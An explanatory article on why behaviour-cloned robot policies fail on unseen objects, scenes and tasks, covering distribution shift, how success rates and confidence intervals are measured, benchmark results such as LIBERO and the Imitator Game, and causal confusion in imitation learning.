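# Behaviour cloning on unseen tasks and objects: why it fails and what pretraining changes

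## What behaviour cloning is and what counts as unseen

Behaviour cloning trains robots by supervised learning. A person performs a task many times with the robot, usually by steering it remotely, and a neural network learns to reproduce the person's commands from the robot's sensor recordings. Most large robot-learning projects now use some form of this method. Its best-known weakness is that a network that does a task reliably in the setting of the recordings may fail with another object, in another room or on another task. Some of these changes are much harder to handle than others, and researchers do not always mean the same thing by an "unseen" task or object.

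A robot arm has to put a red mug on a shelf. Many times a second, its computer receives an observation, which consists of images from one or more cameras and the angles of the arm's joints. It then outputs an action, such as the position each joint should reach a fraction of a second later. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps the observation to the action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the mug is on the shelf or time runs out. A demonstration is a recording of the observation and action at every step of a successful episode.

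The amounts of data can be small. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) recorded observations and actions 50 times a second and needed about 50 demonstrations, or ten minutes of recording, for each two-armed task. This gives some 30,000 pairs of observation and action but at most about 50 starting positions of the object. The number of starting positions matters more if the robot will have to handle the mug in a new place.

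### The training objective

In its simplest form behaviour cloning ignores the order of the steps and pools all the demonstrations into one set of pairs (o, a), where o is an observation and a is the action the demonstrator took. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the objective as a search for the policy π that does the following:

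maximise Σ log π(a | o) over all demonstrated pairs (o, a)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a given observation o. The sum is high when the policy assigns high probability to the demonstrator's actions at the moments the demonstrator took them. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A demonstrated action that the policy gave probability 0.9 lowers the sum by about 0.1, while one it gave probability 0.01 lowers the sum by about 4.6.

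The sum has no term for mugs or shelves. The user wants a high probability that an episode ends in success when the policy is moving the arm, but the objective captures this only indirectly, through the demonstrator's example. It also doesn't constrain what the policy does at observations missing from the pool, where the network's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

Behaviour cloning also has difficulty when the demonstrator does the same thing in two ways. Suppose half of the demonstrations reach around an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that can represent only a single best guess with some spread around it will tend towards the average of the two paths, which runs into the obstacle. Much of the work on policy design since 2023 concerns this problem.

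### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

Histories of behaviour cloning usually start with ALVINN, a road-following network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. The first version, described in *ALVINN*, had a single hidden layer of 29 units. It took in a coarse camera image and laser range readings and chose among 45 steering directions. It drove a converted van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 artificial road images, each labelled with the correct steering direction, rather than on a person's driving. In the 1991 follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network learned from about five minutes of a person's steering. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training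 data.

Pomerleau had already met two problems that researchers still work on. Networks trained on artificial roads with gentle curves did badly when the test road had a sharp bend. The recordings also never showed how to return to the middle of the road from the edge, because a person who drives well stays in the middle. Pomerleau addressed the second problem by shifting each camera image sideways in software to produce 14 extra views in which the van seemed to be off-centre, and correcting the steering direction for each.

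Researchers adopted behaviour cloning for robot manipulation, the handling of objects with arms and grippers, for practical reasons. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, improves a policy by trial and error. In a task like the mug, the only reward signal comes at the very end, which random attempts seldom reach, whereas a demonstration provides a target action at every step. Cloning also needs no physical model of the task. Zhao and colleagues give the example of prying the lid off a condiment cup, where imitating the motion is much easier than modelling the contact forces and the bending plastic. Finally, predicting a demonstrator's next action is similar enough to predicting the next word of a text that robotics researchers could borrow the large networks and training methods of language modelling.

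Three types of policy recur in the recent literature. Zhao and colleagues introduced the first, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers). From one observation, it predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out as a unit. This was meant to give small errors fewer chances to build up. ACT reached 80 to 90% success on tasks such as slotting a battery into place when tested in the same setting as the demonstrations. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large robot-training effort since then has used chunks.

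Diffusion Policy (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also produces sequences of actions, but it starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a movement. This lets the network represent both the left and the right way around the obstacle and commit to one in each attempt. It is now less clear how much this ability matters, because Lazzati and colleagues found little such variety in the diffusion policies they trained.

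A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained on robot data. It takes an instruction ℓ, such as "put the red mug on the shelf", as well as the observation, so the objective becomes the sum of log π(a | o, ℓ). Many VLAs have a separate part, the action expert, that turns the vision-language model's features into movements. One such model is π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested it on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data. Another is GR00T, which the chip maker NVIDIA develops for humanoid robots. The model in *GR00T N1* (2025) has 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion of them in the vision-language part, and outputs chunks of 16 actions. NVIDIA (2026) has since released version N1.7.

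Some of the newest systems stretch the definition of cloning. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained *π0.7*, the successor to these Physical Intelligence models, partly on failed episodes and on recordings of earlier policies, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. At test time the user asks for a fast, high-quality episode without mistakes. The network still learns by predicting recorded actions, but some of those actions are not worth copying.

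### Two kinds of shift

A cloned policy performs worse when its observations or instruction differ from those in the demonstrations. This difference is called distribution shift, and it has two sources.

If someone moves the mug or swaps it for another, the difference from the demonstrations is visible in the first camera image, before the arm has moved. If someone asks for a different task, the difference is in the instruction, even if the scene looks the same. The policy can also cause a change itself, even when the mug and the shelf start exactly as they were in the demonstrations. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and tips the mug, the camera shows a leaning mug, which no demonstrator produced, and the next action is a guess. This is how compounding error begins, and it can ruin an episode even when the scene and task have not changed.

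In practice the two sources are hard to tell apart, because a change in the world often causes the policy to make its own errors. An unfamiliar handle makes the first grasp slightly worse, which puts the robot in a situation that a demonstrator would not have got into with either the old mug or the new one. A video of the failure shows a missed grasp but little about its cause. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives a similar example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, possibly because the position estimate is out of date, the grasp is unsuitable or the movement is late. To separate the two sources, an experimenter has to test the policy on the unchanged task as well and compare the results.

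### From a moved mug to a new task

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes to a base task by how they affect a policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. One change can be all three. Within these categories, the paper distinguishes 22 finer axes, such as camera viewpoint, object pose and the verb in the instruction.

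Their scheme classifies changes but does not rank them. For the mug, we can roughly rank the difficulty of changes by how much of the demonstrated behaviour is still correct after each one.

| Change | With the mug | Type of change | What still holds from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New surroundings | Different paint on the wall behind the shelf | Visual | The entire motion |
| New position | The same mug, 20 cm to the left | Visual, behavioural | The grip and the placing, but not the reach |
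| New mug | A wider mug with a thick handle | Visual, behavioural | The order of the steps, but not the exact grip |
| New kind of object | A wine glass | Visual, semantic, behavioural | The goal of getting it onto the shelf |
| New task | "Pour out the mug" | Semantic, behavioural | What the mug looks like and perhaps how to hold it |

Going from a new mug to a new kind of object is a larger step than the change in appearance suggests. A vision-language model may well recognise a wine glass, but recognising it does not establish how to grip it, a point the *Physical AI* survey makes about new cups. With a new task, even a perfect grip is not enough, because no demonstration contains the motion that should follow. Surveys often draw a single line between new objects and new tasks. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, separates generalisation within a task, across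 objects and scenes, from generalisation between tasks, and calls generalisation as a whole an unresolved problem.

The rows are ordered by what each change demands, but measured success may not follow that order. If every demonstration began with the mug in the same spot, a policy may fail when the mug is moved 20 cm but succeed with a wider mug in the original spot. A tin can about the size of the mug is a new kind of object, but it may be easier to grasp than an oddly shaped mug. Changes also occur together, whereas Gao, Belkhale and colleagues deliberately limit their scheme to one at a time.

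### Training regimes, and two slippery terms

How well a policy performs on any of these rows depends on its earlier training. An untrained policy has random weights, so if it is connected to the arm, it produces movements unrelated to the mug. A policy trained from scratch has learned from no robot data except demonstrations of the target task, although its image encoder, the part that turns pictures into features, may have been pretrained on ordinary photographs. A fine-tuned policy was trained first on other data, perhaps thousands of hours of other robots doing other tasks, and then on demonstrations of the mug task. Some developers, including NVIDIA, call this last step post-training.

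A policy is tested zero-shot when it attempts a task without having had any demonstrations of that task or fine-tuning on it. The term describes the test, so the same pretrained network can give a zero-shot result on a task with mugs and later, after training on recorded mug demonstrations, a fine-tuned result. Comparing a zero-shot policy with one trained from scratch is lopsided because only the policy trained from scratch has had demonstrations of the task.

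Papers use "from scratch" in different ways. Chi and colleagues use an image encoder "without pretraining", so every weight in the policy is learned from the robot task. Ai and colleagues use the phrase for generalist policies that don't start from a pretrained vision-language model, however much robot data they are trained on. Elsewhere in the same paper, it means training new copies of π0.7, whose design includes a pretrained vision-language model, on subsets of the laundry data. So when a paper claims that pretraining beats training from scratch, the pretraining may be on photographs, language or robot data.

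"Unseen" is harder to define, because a test can be new in some respects and familiar in others. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in new homes, but putting dishes in a sink was not a new kind of chore for the model. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded shirts on a large industrial two-armed robot, although the training set had no laundry data from that robot. It did contain a great deal of folding by a smaller robot, so it was the combination of task and robot that was unseen.

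Whether a task is unseen depends on the training data, and even a developer can be unsure what that data contains. Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model *π0.7* (2026) presents loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as a task for which nobody had collected demonstrations. After a long search, the staff found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus related recordings in DROID, a public dataset. Those episodes look quite different from the test, so the result is only somewhat less interesting. But the staff searched because the behaviour was surprising, and few published results get that kind of check. Ai and colleagues concede that data so large and varied makes it hard in practice to establish which tasks are truly unseen.

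### LIBERO

Testing on real robots is slow and laboratories have different setups, so a large share of published comparisons use simulation, and many of those use LIBERO. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 tasks in which a simulated arm follows a written instruction, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl in it. Human experts recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by remote control. The simulator checks logical conditions, such as whether the bowl is in the drawer, and ends the episode as a success once all of them hold.

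The tasks fall into suites. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial all require placing a bowl on a plate, and each scene contains two identical bowls that differ only in location. In LIBERO-Object, the arm picks up a different object in each of the ten tasks. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal have the same objects and layout but different goals. The other 100 tasks mix these differences, and Liu and colleagues split them into 90 short tasks, LIBERO-90, and ten long ones, LIBERO-Long.

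LIBERO was designed for lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and loses access to the earlier data. Used this way, the suites isolate kinds of change, because each new task differs from the last in location, object or goal. Later work often trains and tests on the same tasks instead. Lazzati and colleagues, for instance, train on the demonstrations of LIBERO-90 and measure success on those same 90 tasks, so the policy has been trained on 50 demonstrations of every task in the test. A high score in that setting is evidence of good imitation close to the data. A policy can score well on LIBERO-Object in the same way without having to pick up any object that was missing from its training set.

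## How low success falls and how it is measured

Suppose a policy puts a red mug on a shelf in nine attempts out of ten, but succeeds in only one out of ten on a new task. In manipulation, a 10% success rate is usually above chance, because a policy with no information about the task would succeed at a rate much closer to zero. The main problem with this figure is that ten attempts are too few to distinguish a true rate of 3% from one of 35%. It also doesn't show how the other nine attempts failed.

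### Chance level

Putting a mug on a shelf has no obvious chance score, unlike answering a multiple-choice question. Random commands would have to move the gripper to the mug, close it there, lift the mug and open the gripper over the shelf, in that order and before time runs out. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) measured how often random commands succeed on the benchmark's 90 simulated tasks, most of which require the robot to remember something it saw earlier. They ran each task 50 times, drawing every action at random. Only one of the 4,500 episodes succeeded, and its goal condition no longer held when the episode ended.

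Measurements like this are rare, and rarer still for untrained policies, which behave somewhat differently from random actions. A network with random weights tends to respond to similar images with similar actions, so it may push the arm steadily in one direction where random actions would make it jitter. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested 10,000 such networks on simulated arms that only had to reach a point, which is just the first stage of moving a mug. With one joint and a reward that grew as the hand approached the target, some networks came close to the best possible score in a few episodes, probably because the hand happened to start near the target. With two joints and a reward only within 5 cm of the target, the networks failed wherever the arm started.

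Running a random policy to measure its success rate avoids the errors that easily arise in estimates on paper. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) considers a policy that describes each movement by 14 coordinates, choosing from 50 values for twelve of them and from 100 for the other two. The paper gives the probability of a correct random movement as 1 in 800, a figure obtained by adding up the options. But all 14 choices have to be right at once, so the numbers of options multiply, and the probability is about 1 in 2.4 × 10²⁴. This second figure is too low, because a gripper that lands one value away from the right one will often do just as well.

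Chance is much higher when a policy can already handle the objects and only has to choose one. With N equally likely objects, a competent policy that ignores the instruction picks the right one with probability 1/N. Cherepanov and colleagues appear to have found such a case when they fine-tuned π0.5 on 14 of their tasks without giving it any memory of earlier images. In seven of these tasks, the robot had to choose among three, five or six candidates using a cue that was no longer visible. It succeeded in 33 of 140 episodes (24%), while a policy that can grasp would get about 35 by guessing. Random actions succeed 0.02% of the time on this benchmark. The match does not prove that π0.5 was guessing, because other kinds of failure could produce the same total.

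Faults in a benchmark can also raise the score of a policy that hasn't done the task. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated scenes were scored as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. The same five passed in every evaluation, so a policy that never moved would have scored 2.5%. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes an automatic check that passes a bottle-shaking task once the bottle is 3 cm off the table, even if the bottle is never shaken. When reported success on an unseen task is only a few per cent, errors like these could account for all of it.

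### Stages and partial progress

Most tasks have several stages, and failing at any one of them fails the episode. If reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing the mug each succeed half the time once the previous stage has succeeded, the whole task succeeds in 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of episodes. At 90% per stage, it would succeed in 66%. A policy can therefore keep a fair amount of skill at every stage and still score near zero, and the same loss of skill makes success fall more steeply on a long task than on a short one.

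The success rate also stops distinguishing between policies when it is near zero. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, argues that a policy that almost succeeds is very different from one that does nothing. The team therefore also scores task completion by checking off milestones for each task, automatically in simulation and by hand on real robots. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of one policy's 200 episodes. The success rate counts those episodes as failures, the same as episodes in which the robot drops the cup at the last moment.

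In the four-stage example, half the episodes get through the first stage, a quarter through the second, and so on. The average share of stages completed is therefore 23%, which is much easier to tell from zero than 6%. But partial scores need a baseline, because part of the goal may already be met at the start. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) tested five policies on 36 held-out tasks, and none completed any of its 360 episodes. About 12.3% of the destination slots held a correct workpiece at the start, and 11 to 12.5% did at the end. When only pieces that the robot had newly moved into place are counted, the best policy, π0.5, scored 0.4% and the other four scored zero.

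The rules for ending an episode also affect the measured success rate. The TRI team found that its policies turned a mug right side up more often on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator ended episodes at a fixed time, while a person decided when to stop the real robot. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real recordings, the real robot's success rate dropped to a level similar to the simulator's. The team also deliberately made its tasks hard, aiming for about 50% success so that differences between policies would be visible. A fall from 80% to 20% means little unless both tests had the same rules and difficulty.

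### How many trials a result needs

A zero-shot policy in *Pre-Training for Robots* failed all 30 of its trials, but its true success rate could still be near 10%. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, the probability that it fails 30 trials in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Several recent robotics papers report the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

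(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of zero width when there are no successes, but ten failed trials can't show that the true success rate is exactly zero. The Wilson interval still has a nonzero width in this case. In the table below, the rows for ten trials come from *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) and the row for 4 of 30 comes from *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026). The other rows are calculated with the Wilson formula.

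| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 to 40% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24 to 76% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0 to 11% |
| 4 of 30 | 13% | 5 to 30% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40 to 60% |
| 0 of 360 | 0% | 0 to 1% |

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. Gao and colleagues calculate in the *Physical AI* survey that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. By the same method, distinguishing 5% from 15% takes about 140. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark that runs ten episodes per task, treats its single-task results as coarse and recommends at least 100 episodes for finer comparisons. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also estimates that measuring a single success rate takes about 100 real trials. It notes that RoboArena, which ran thousands of trials at seven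 institutions, reported no confidence intervals.

This matters little for a fall from 90% to 10%, which shows up in ten trials, but it matters for ranking policies that have all fallen close to zero. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because trials that share a robot and an operator are not fully independent. They describe only one trained network, and training it again on the same demonstrations could produce a better or worse policy. The TRI team's intervals leave out this variation too.

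### The Imitator Game

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested nine models on unseen tasks, with and without pretraining on other tasks, and with and without demonstrations of the new task. They tested three of the models with three video encoders each, for a total of 15 variants. The robot receives a video of a person doing a task and must repeat the task in its own scene. VLAs get a detailed written description of the video instead.

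The benchmark has four levels of mismatch between the video and the robot's scene. At L0, the objects and layout are the same, so copying the person's motion would work. At L1, the same objects are in different places. At L2, an object is replaced by another of the same kind, such as a glass teapot for a ceramic one. At L3, the replacement has a different function, and the robot has to achieve the same result in another way, for instance by filling a cup from a tap when the person used a teapot.

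These levels resemble the moved mug, the new mug and the new kind of object, but they do not measure how unfamiliar a scene is to the policy. Zhou and colleagues provided 50 demonstrations of each training task at each level, always with the same substitution. So a policy that attempts a training task at L3 has already had demonstrations with the substitute object.

The five held-out tasks are putting away a remote control, scanning a milk carton, pouring from a kettle, picking up food and folding a box. They are simpler than the five training tasks in the comparison, which include hanging a mug on a rack and folding a towel. They also resemble tasks in the training data, the largest version of which includes scanning a pill bottle and pouring liquid into a mug.

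Each variant attempted the held-out tasks under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, it had trained only on 15, 30 or 45 other tasks. In the from-scratch condition, it trained only on ten demonstrations of each held-out task. In the third condition, it pretrained on the other tasks and then fine-tuned on the same ten demonstrations. Each simulated success rate is an average over at least 200 episodes.

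"From scratch" here means without pretraining on this benchmark's own tasks. The four VLAs (OpenVLA, RDT-1B, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5) still start from published checkpoints with substantial robot training, and the π0.5 checkpoint had already been adapted to the DROID robot data. By the usual definition, they are fine-tuned policies even in this condition. The other eleven variants have had no earlier robot training. Two of them, XSkill and UniSkill, learn a representation of skills that human and robot videos share. The other nine are versions of ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, which predicts actions from a learned vocabulary of action chunks. These nine start with random weights in the part that produces actions, but they process the human video with a frozen encoder (DINOv2, SigLIP2 or VideoMAE) pretrained on images or video.

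The simulation results are success rates, averaged over the three pretraining sizes wherever there was pretraining:

| Policy | Earlier robot training | Training tasks | Zero-shot | "From scratch" | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Yes | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| RDT-1B | Yes | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| GR00T N1.6 | Yes | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
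| UniSkill | No | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| XSkill | No | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Diffusion Policy, DINOv2 | No | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Diffusion Policy, SigLIP2 | No | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Diffusion Policy, VideoMAE | No | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| VQ-BeT, DINOv2 | No | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| VQ-BeT, SigLIP2 | No | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| VQ-BeT, VideoMAE | No | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
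| ACT, DINOv2 | No | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| ACT, SigLIP2 | No | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| ACT, VideoMAE | No | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Across the 15 variants, average success falls from 0.58 on the training tasks to 0.06 zero-shot on the new ones, even though the new tasks are simpler. ACT with DINOv2 drops from 0.81, the best result on the training tasks, to 0.02. Pretraining on more tasks does not help here, as average zero-shot success is 0.07 after 15 tasks and 0.06 after 45.

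The zero-shot policies still completed between 12 and 27% of the sub-goals, which for the kettle are reaching it, lifting it, moving it over the cup and tilting it. The four-stage example gives about the same figure when each stage has a 50% chance of success. Results on other benchmarks are similar. Cherepanov and colleagues cite a related project in which a version of OpenVLA succeeded in 42% of episodes on five trained memory tasks and 7% on 18 held-out ones. Adding a memory module raised these rates to 84% and 23%.

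Ten demonstrations made a large difference. Average success was 0.35 from scratch and 0.51 with pretraining, but results varied widely between models. Pretraining raised Diffusion Policy with DINOv2 from 0.13 to 0.54, but ACT with DINOv2 only from 0.76 to 0.84. RDT-1B and two versions of VQ-BeT did worse with pretraining. One of those two, VQ-BeT with DINOv2, had the best zero-shot score in the table, so doing better without demonstrations did not mean it learned better from them. Each result comes from about 200 episodes, so a difference as small as π0.5's, 0.80 against 0.85, could be noise. The VLA scores may also be lower than full fine-tuning would give, because Zhou and colleagues froze the vision-language part of each model to save computation.

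Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the policies use the video at all. On the training tasks, they replaced the video with one of an unrelated task and left the robot's scene unchanged. Diffusion Policy's success rate fell from 67% to zero. ACT still did the original task in 30% of episodes, so it was evidently recognising some tasks from the scene alone. A 30% success rate with the right video would therefore not show that such a policy had understood the video.

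### The same tasks on a real robot

On a real two-armed robot, zero-shot success was higher and most other results were lower. Zhou and colleagues tested four of the models on the robot, with five trials for each task and level, and human judges decided from recordings whether each attempt had succeeded. XSkill, the best of the four, scored 0.63 on the training tasks, 0.29 zero-shot, 0.28 from scratch and 0.49 after pretraining and fine-tuning. It therefore did about as well with pretraining alone as with ten demonstrations of the task and no pretraining.

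Zero-shot success also rose with the number of pretraining tasks, unlike in simulation. From 15 tasks to 45, XSkill rose from 0.24 to 0.33, ACT from 0.22 to 0.30 and Diffusion Policy from 0.19 to 0.25. π0.5, the only one of the four models that received a description of the video instead of the video itself, stayed at about 0.04. The abstract's statement that every model falls below 13% zero-shot therefore applies only to simulation.

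The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since the same four averaged 0.07 zero-shot in simulation. Human judges may be more lenient than automatic checks, although the two kinds of score correlated well (r = 0.86) on simulated episodes. The demonstrations also came from different sources, with people steering the real robot and a motion planner producing the simulated movements. The paper's breakdown of the 5,000 real-robot comparisons lists none for zero-shot policies, so it is unclear how the judges came to score them.

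The levels affected performance less than the abstract suggests when it describes a collapse at L3. After fine-tuning, average success on the real robot was 0.42 at L0, 0.42 at L1, 0.39 at L2 and 0.29 at L3, a fall of about a third from L0 to L3. In simulation, L2 was the hardest level, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to the robot having to switch arms there. The level hardly mattered for zero-shot policies on the real robot, which scored 0.23 at L0 and 0.25 at L3 after 45 pretraining tasks. Having the same objects as in the video apparently helps little when the whole task is new.

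### Does cloning collapse without pretraining?

Only some of these numbers fit the claim that behaviour cloning collapses on new tasks without pretraining. With no demonstrations of the new task, even policies pretrained on 45 other tasks mostly failed in simulation. With ten demonstrations, the outcome depended on the design of the policy. Diffusion Policy's results fit the claim, but ACT's contradict it, because ACT with DINOv2 reached 0.76 without any other robot data, more than 11 of the 15 variants achieved after pretraining. The two policies had the same demonstrations and video encoder, but the experiment does not isolate what made the difference.

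ACT's result may be partly due to the simulation. The planner moved the arm through waypoints that the researchers had set by hand, and such demonstrations are probably more uniform than a person's, and so easier to copy. On the real robot, ACT's success rate was only 0.22 from scratch and 0.35 with pretraining. The other three models tested there also did better with pretraining.

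## Why new objects and scenes break a cloned policy

Suppose a blue bowl replaces the red mug from the training data. Many different networks would fit the mug data equally well, but they can respond differently to the bowl. Training on more varied objects and rooms leaves fewer networks that fit the data, and for simple tasks it has raised success in unfamiliar places to about 90%.

### What the training loss leaves open

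Let ℓ(π, o) be the error of policy π at observation o, for instance the squared distance between its action and the one a demonstrator would take there. Behaviour cloning makes this average small over p_demo, the distribution of observations in the demonstrations. The user cares about the same average over p_use, the distribution of observations the robot meets later:

training error = E[ℓ(π, o)], o ~ p_demo

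error in use = E[ℓ(π, o)], o ~ p_use

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh et al., 2024) uses the statistical term covariate shift for the case where the observations change but the right action for any given observation does not. A policy with no training error can still have a large error in use, because the first average does not limit ℓ at observations that p_demo leaves out.

If the two distributions contain the same situations in different proportions, there is a standard correction. Each demonstrated observation gets the weight w(o) = p_use(o) / p_demo(o), and the weighted training error then equals the error in use:

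E[ℓ(π, o)], o ~ p_use = E[w(o) ℓ(π, o)], o ~ p_demo

Suppose the mug stood on the left half of the table in 10% of the demonstrations but will stand there half the time when the policy is used. Training then counts each left-hand demonstration five times and each right-hand one 0.56 times. The blue bowl appears in no demonstrations, so p_demo is zero and the weight, which divides by p_demo, is undefined. With no bowl demonstrations to count more heavily, reweighting can only change which mug scenes the policy fits best.

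Camera images never repeat exactly, even across two episodes with the same red mug. How well the policy handles a new image depends on whether the features the network computes from it resemble those of the training images. If those features ignore colour, a blue mug produces nearly the same features as a red one. But if every mug in the data is red, the training loss doesn't penalise the network for relying on colour.

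For example, a policy might have to choose how far along a table to move the gripper, using two numbers from the image: r, the position of the reddest patch, and t, the position of the tallest object. In the demonstrations, the mug is both the reddest and the tallest thing on the table, so r always equals t. In the test scene, there is a blue bowl at 30 cm and a red cloth lying flat at 80 cm.

| Scene | r | t | Right position | Colour policy (a = r) | Height policy (a = t) |
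|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug, first demonstration | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Red mug, second demonstration | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Blue bowl and red cloth | 80 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 30 |

Both policies have zero training error, and so does every mixture a = λr + (1 − λ)t. With λ = 0.5, the gripper goes to 55 cm, where there is nothing. A thousand more demonstrations with the red mug alone would not distinguish these policies, because r = t in each demonstration. One demonstration with a blue mug and the red cloth would leave only λ = 0 with zero error. The height policy would still need a grip that suits the bowl.

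Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning Through Pre-Trained Representations*, ran a test much like this in simulation. They trained cloned policies to lift three mugs by the handle, with 60 demonstrations per mug, and tested them on a fourth, holding out each mug in turn. Success on the training mugs was a poor guide to success on the new one. The policy that did best on the training mugs succeeded 71% of the time on them and 29% on the new mug. Another policy, whose image encoder started from random weights, succeeded 49% of the time on the training mugs and 31% on the new one.

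The training objects also included a yellow mug, a pan and a screwdriver. The policy whose encoder started from random weights lifted an unseen spatula in 73% of attempts and a hammer in 59%, but three unseen mugs in only 20 to 41% and a teapot in 5%. A spatula's handle resembles that of a pan or a screwdriver, so the shape of the part to be grasped probably mattered more than whether the training data included that kind of object.

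### Shortcuts and causal confusion

In the table example, redness is a shortcut cue because it predicts the demonstrator's action in the data but isn't the reason for it. A shortcut cue can even be a consequence of the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light and the brake go together, so a network can predict braking well from the light. On the road, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so a policy that brakes only when the light is already on never starts braking. Covering the dashboard makes the network drive better, even though it then has less information.

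To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained policies for two simple control tasks and three Atari games, with and without the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. In the games, a small symbol on the screen showed this action. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the held-out actions more accurately than the others but played worse.

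The paper also reprints results from an earlier study of simulated driving, in which one of two otherwise identical policies received a record of the car's past positions. That policy predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better), but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, against the other policy's 3.4.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for a common form of this confusion, in which a policy that sees recent history repeats its previous action. A policy that sends a robot arm 50 commands a second could easily learn to do this, because the right command usually differs little from the last one. Repeating the last command gives a small average error but fails when the command has to change, such as when the gripper should close on the mug.

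Demonstrations alone generally can't show which features cause the expert's actions. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and several may fit the demonstrations equally well. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that can act on any of these sets. They then either ran it in the environment to see which sets earned high rewards, or asked an expert for the right action in states where the sets led to different actions. Both methods need information beyond the original demonstrations. They tested only games and simple simulated bodies, but the difficulty they describe applies to any cloned policy.

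### Which changes hurt most

Several groups have changed one feature of a scene at a time and measured how much the success rate falls. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, an early real-robot study, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on more than 115,000 demonstrations of 13 skills, then tested it on picking up six objects it had been trained to pick up.

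| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New surrounding objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |

The samples are small. The two new camera angles had 12 attempts each, so 45.8% is 11 successes in 24, with a Wilson interval of 28 to 65%. One comparison is still informative because the backgrounds and the table used the same patterned paper. Putting the paper behind the workspace lowered the success rate by 3 percentage points, while putting it on the table lowered it by 39. The training data contained many backgrounds but only three tables and a single camera angle. In a simulated version with a different mix of training scenes, new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or new surrounding objects. The order of difficulty therefore seems to depend partly on what the demonstrations kept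 fixed.

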